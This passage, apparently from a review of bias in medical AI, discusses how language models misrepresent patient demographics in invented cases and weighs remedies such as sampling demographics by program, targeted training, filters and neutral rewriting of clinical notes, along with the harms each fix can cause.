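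For invented patients, Docking and colleagues suggest telling the model to follow real disease rates or showing it the cases it has already written, but they tested neither. Xing and Gouliev's instruction to follow real rates didn't work. Supplying the figures as well might correct the model's errors about who gets the disease, but it could still put every patient in the largest group. Showing it earlier cases is more promising, because they would indicate which groups were missing.

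### Choosing the patient outside the model

A more reliable method is to have an ordinary program draw each patient's race, sex and age at random in proportion to the real figures, and then have the model write a case about that patient. If a group makes up 40% of real cases, its share of 100 generated cases will typically be within about 5 percentage points of that. When o3-mini generated these details itself, the median error for Black patients was 44 points.

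The program has to draw each patient's characteristics jointly, not one at a time, because a disease may mostly affect older men in one group and younger women in another. Its output can also be only as accurate as the figures it uses. With Agrawal's faulty cancer baseline, for example, it would produce far too many Native American patients. Any group missing from the list would never appear, and a group with 1% of cases would be absent from more than a third of sets of 100 cases (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Teachers may reasonably want to include small groups more often than their share of cases.

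Drawing patients at random doesn't stop the model from stereotyping them. In the audit of simulated patients for HIV prevention, the researchers fixed each patient's sexual orientation in advance, and the model still inferred sexual behavior from it. Preventing this would require drawing sexual behavior at random too, or using a different model.

Further training could in principle change the model itself. Pfohl and colleagues propose training on answers that experts have rewritten, and Huang and colleagues want training aimed at stigmatizing language in notes. Neither group has tried it, so its effect can't yet be compared with the modest gains from reasoning. The results would depend heavily on what the training rewards. Rewarding a model for giving every group the same answer would train it to fail the trans man, who needs a different one.

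### Fixes that cause other harms

Katzman and colleagues argue that making a model represent all groups alike can erase them. In image tagging, for example, giving every group the same mix of tags hides how group membership affects people's lives. In medicine, a model that invents patients could be made to include equal numbers of each race for every disease. This would stop it from over-representing Black patients with hypertension, but it would also teach American students that sickle cell disease is as common in white patients as in Black ones.

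Asking a model to pay more attention to group differences has the reverse problem. When Wang and colleagues tried it, the models' answers reflected more real differences but also included more false ones. A prompt that improved a chatbot's advice on cervical screening might bring back the race correction in its kidney advice. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can specify when a difference matters, so developers would do better to write separate instructions for different medical questions.

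Filters that block offensive material can also block the people they are meant to protect. Katzman and colleagues cite the social network Tumblr, which banned adult content and removed posts from queer communities as a result. Pfohl and colleagues suggest filters that block harmful or biased questions. Such a filter could easily block a gay man's question about anal sex and HIV, leaving him without advice that other patients get.

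Rewriting a doctor's notes in neutral language can preserve the medical facts, though it risks losing them. One of Huang and colleagues' stigmatizing sentences describes a man with cirrhosis as "intermittently noncompliant" because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, and the original puts quotation marks around "trouble" to cast doubt on it. In the neutral version, he hasn't been able to take his medicine consistently because the pharmacy is hard to reach. This keeps both the missed doses and the reason for them, which the next doctor needs to know. A model can keep the reason only if the note includes it. The Dominican patient's physician wrote "noncompliance" and didn't mention the cost of the prescriptions, so no rewrite could have recovered that reason.
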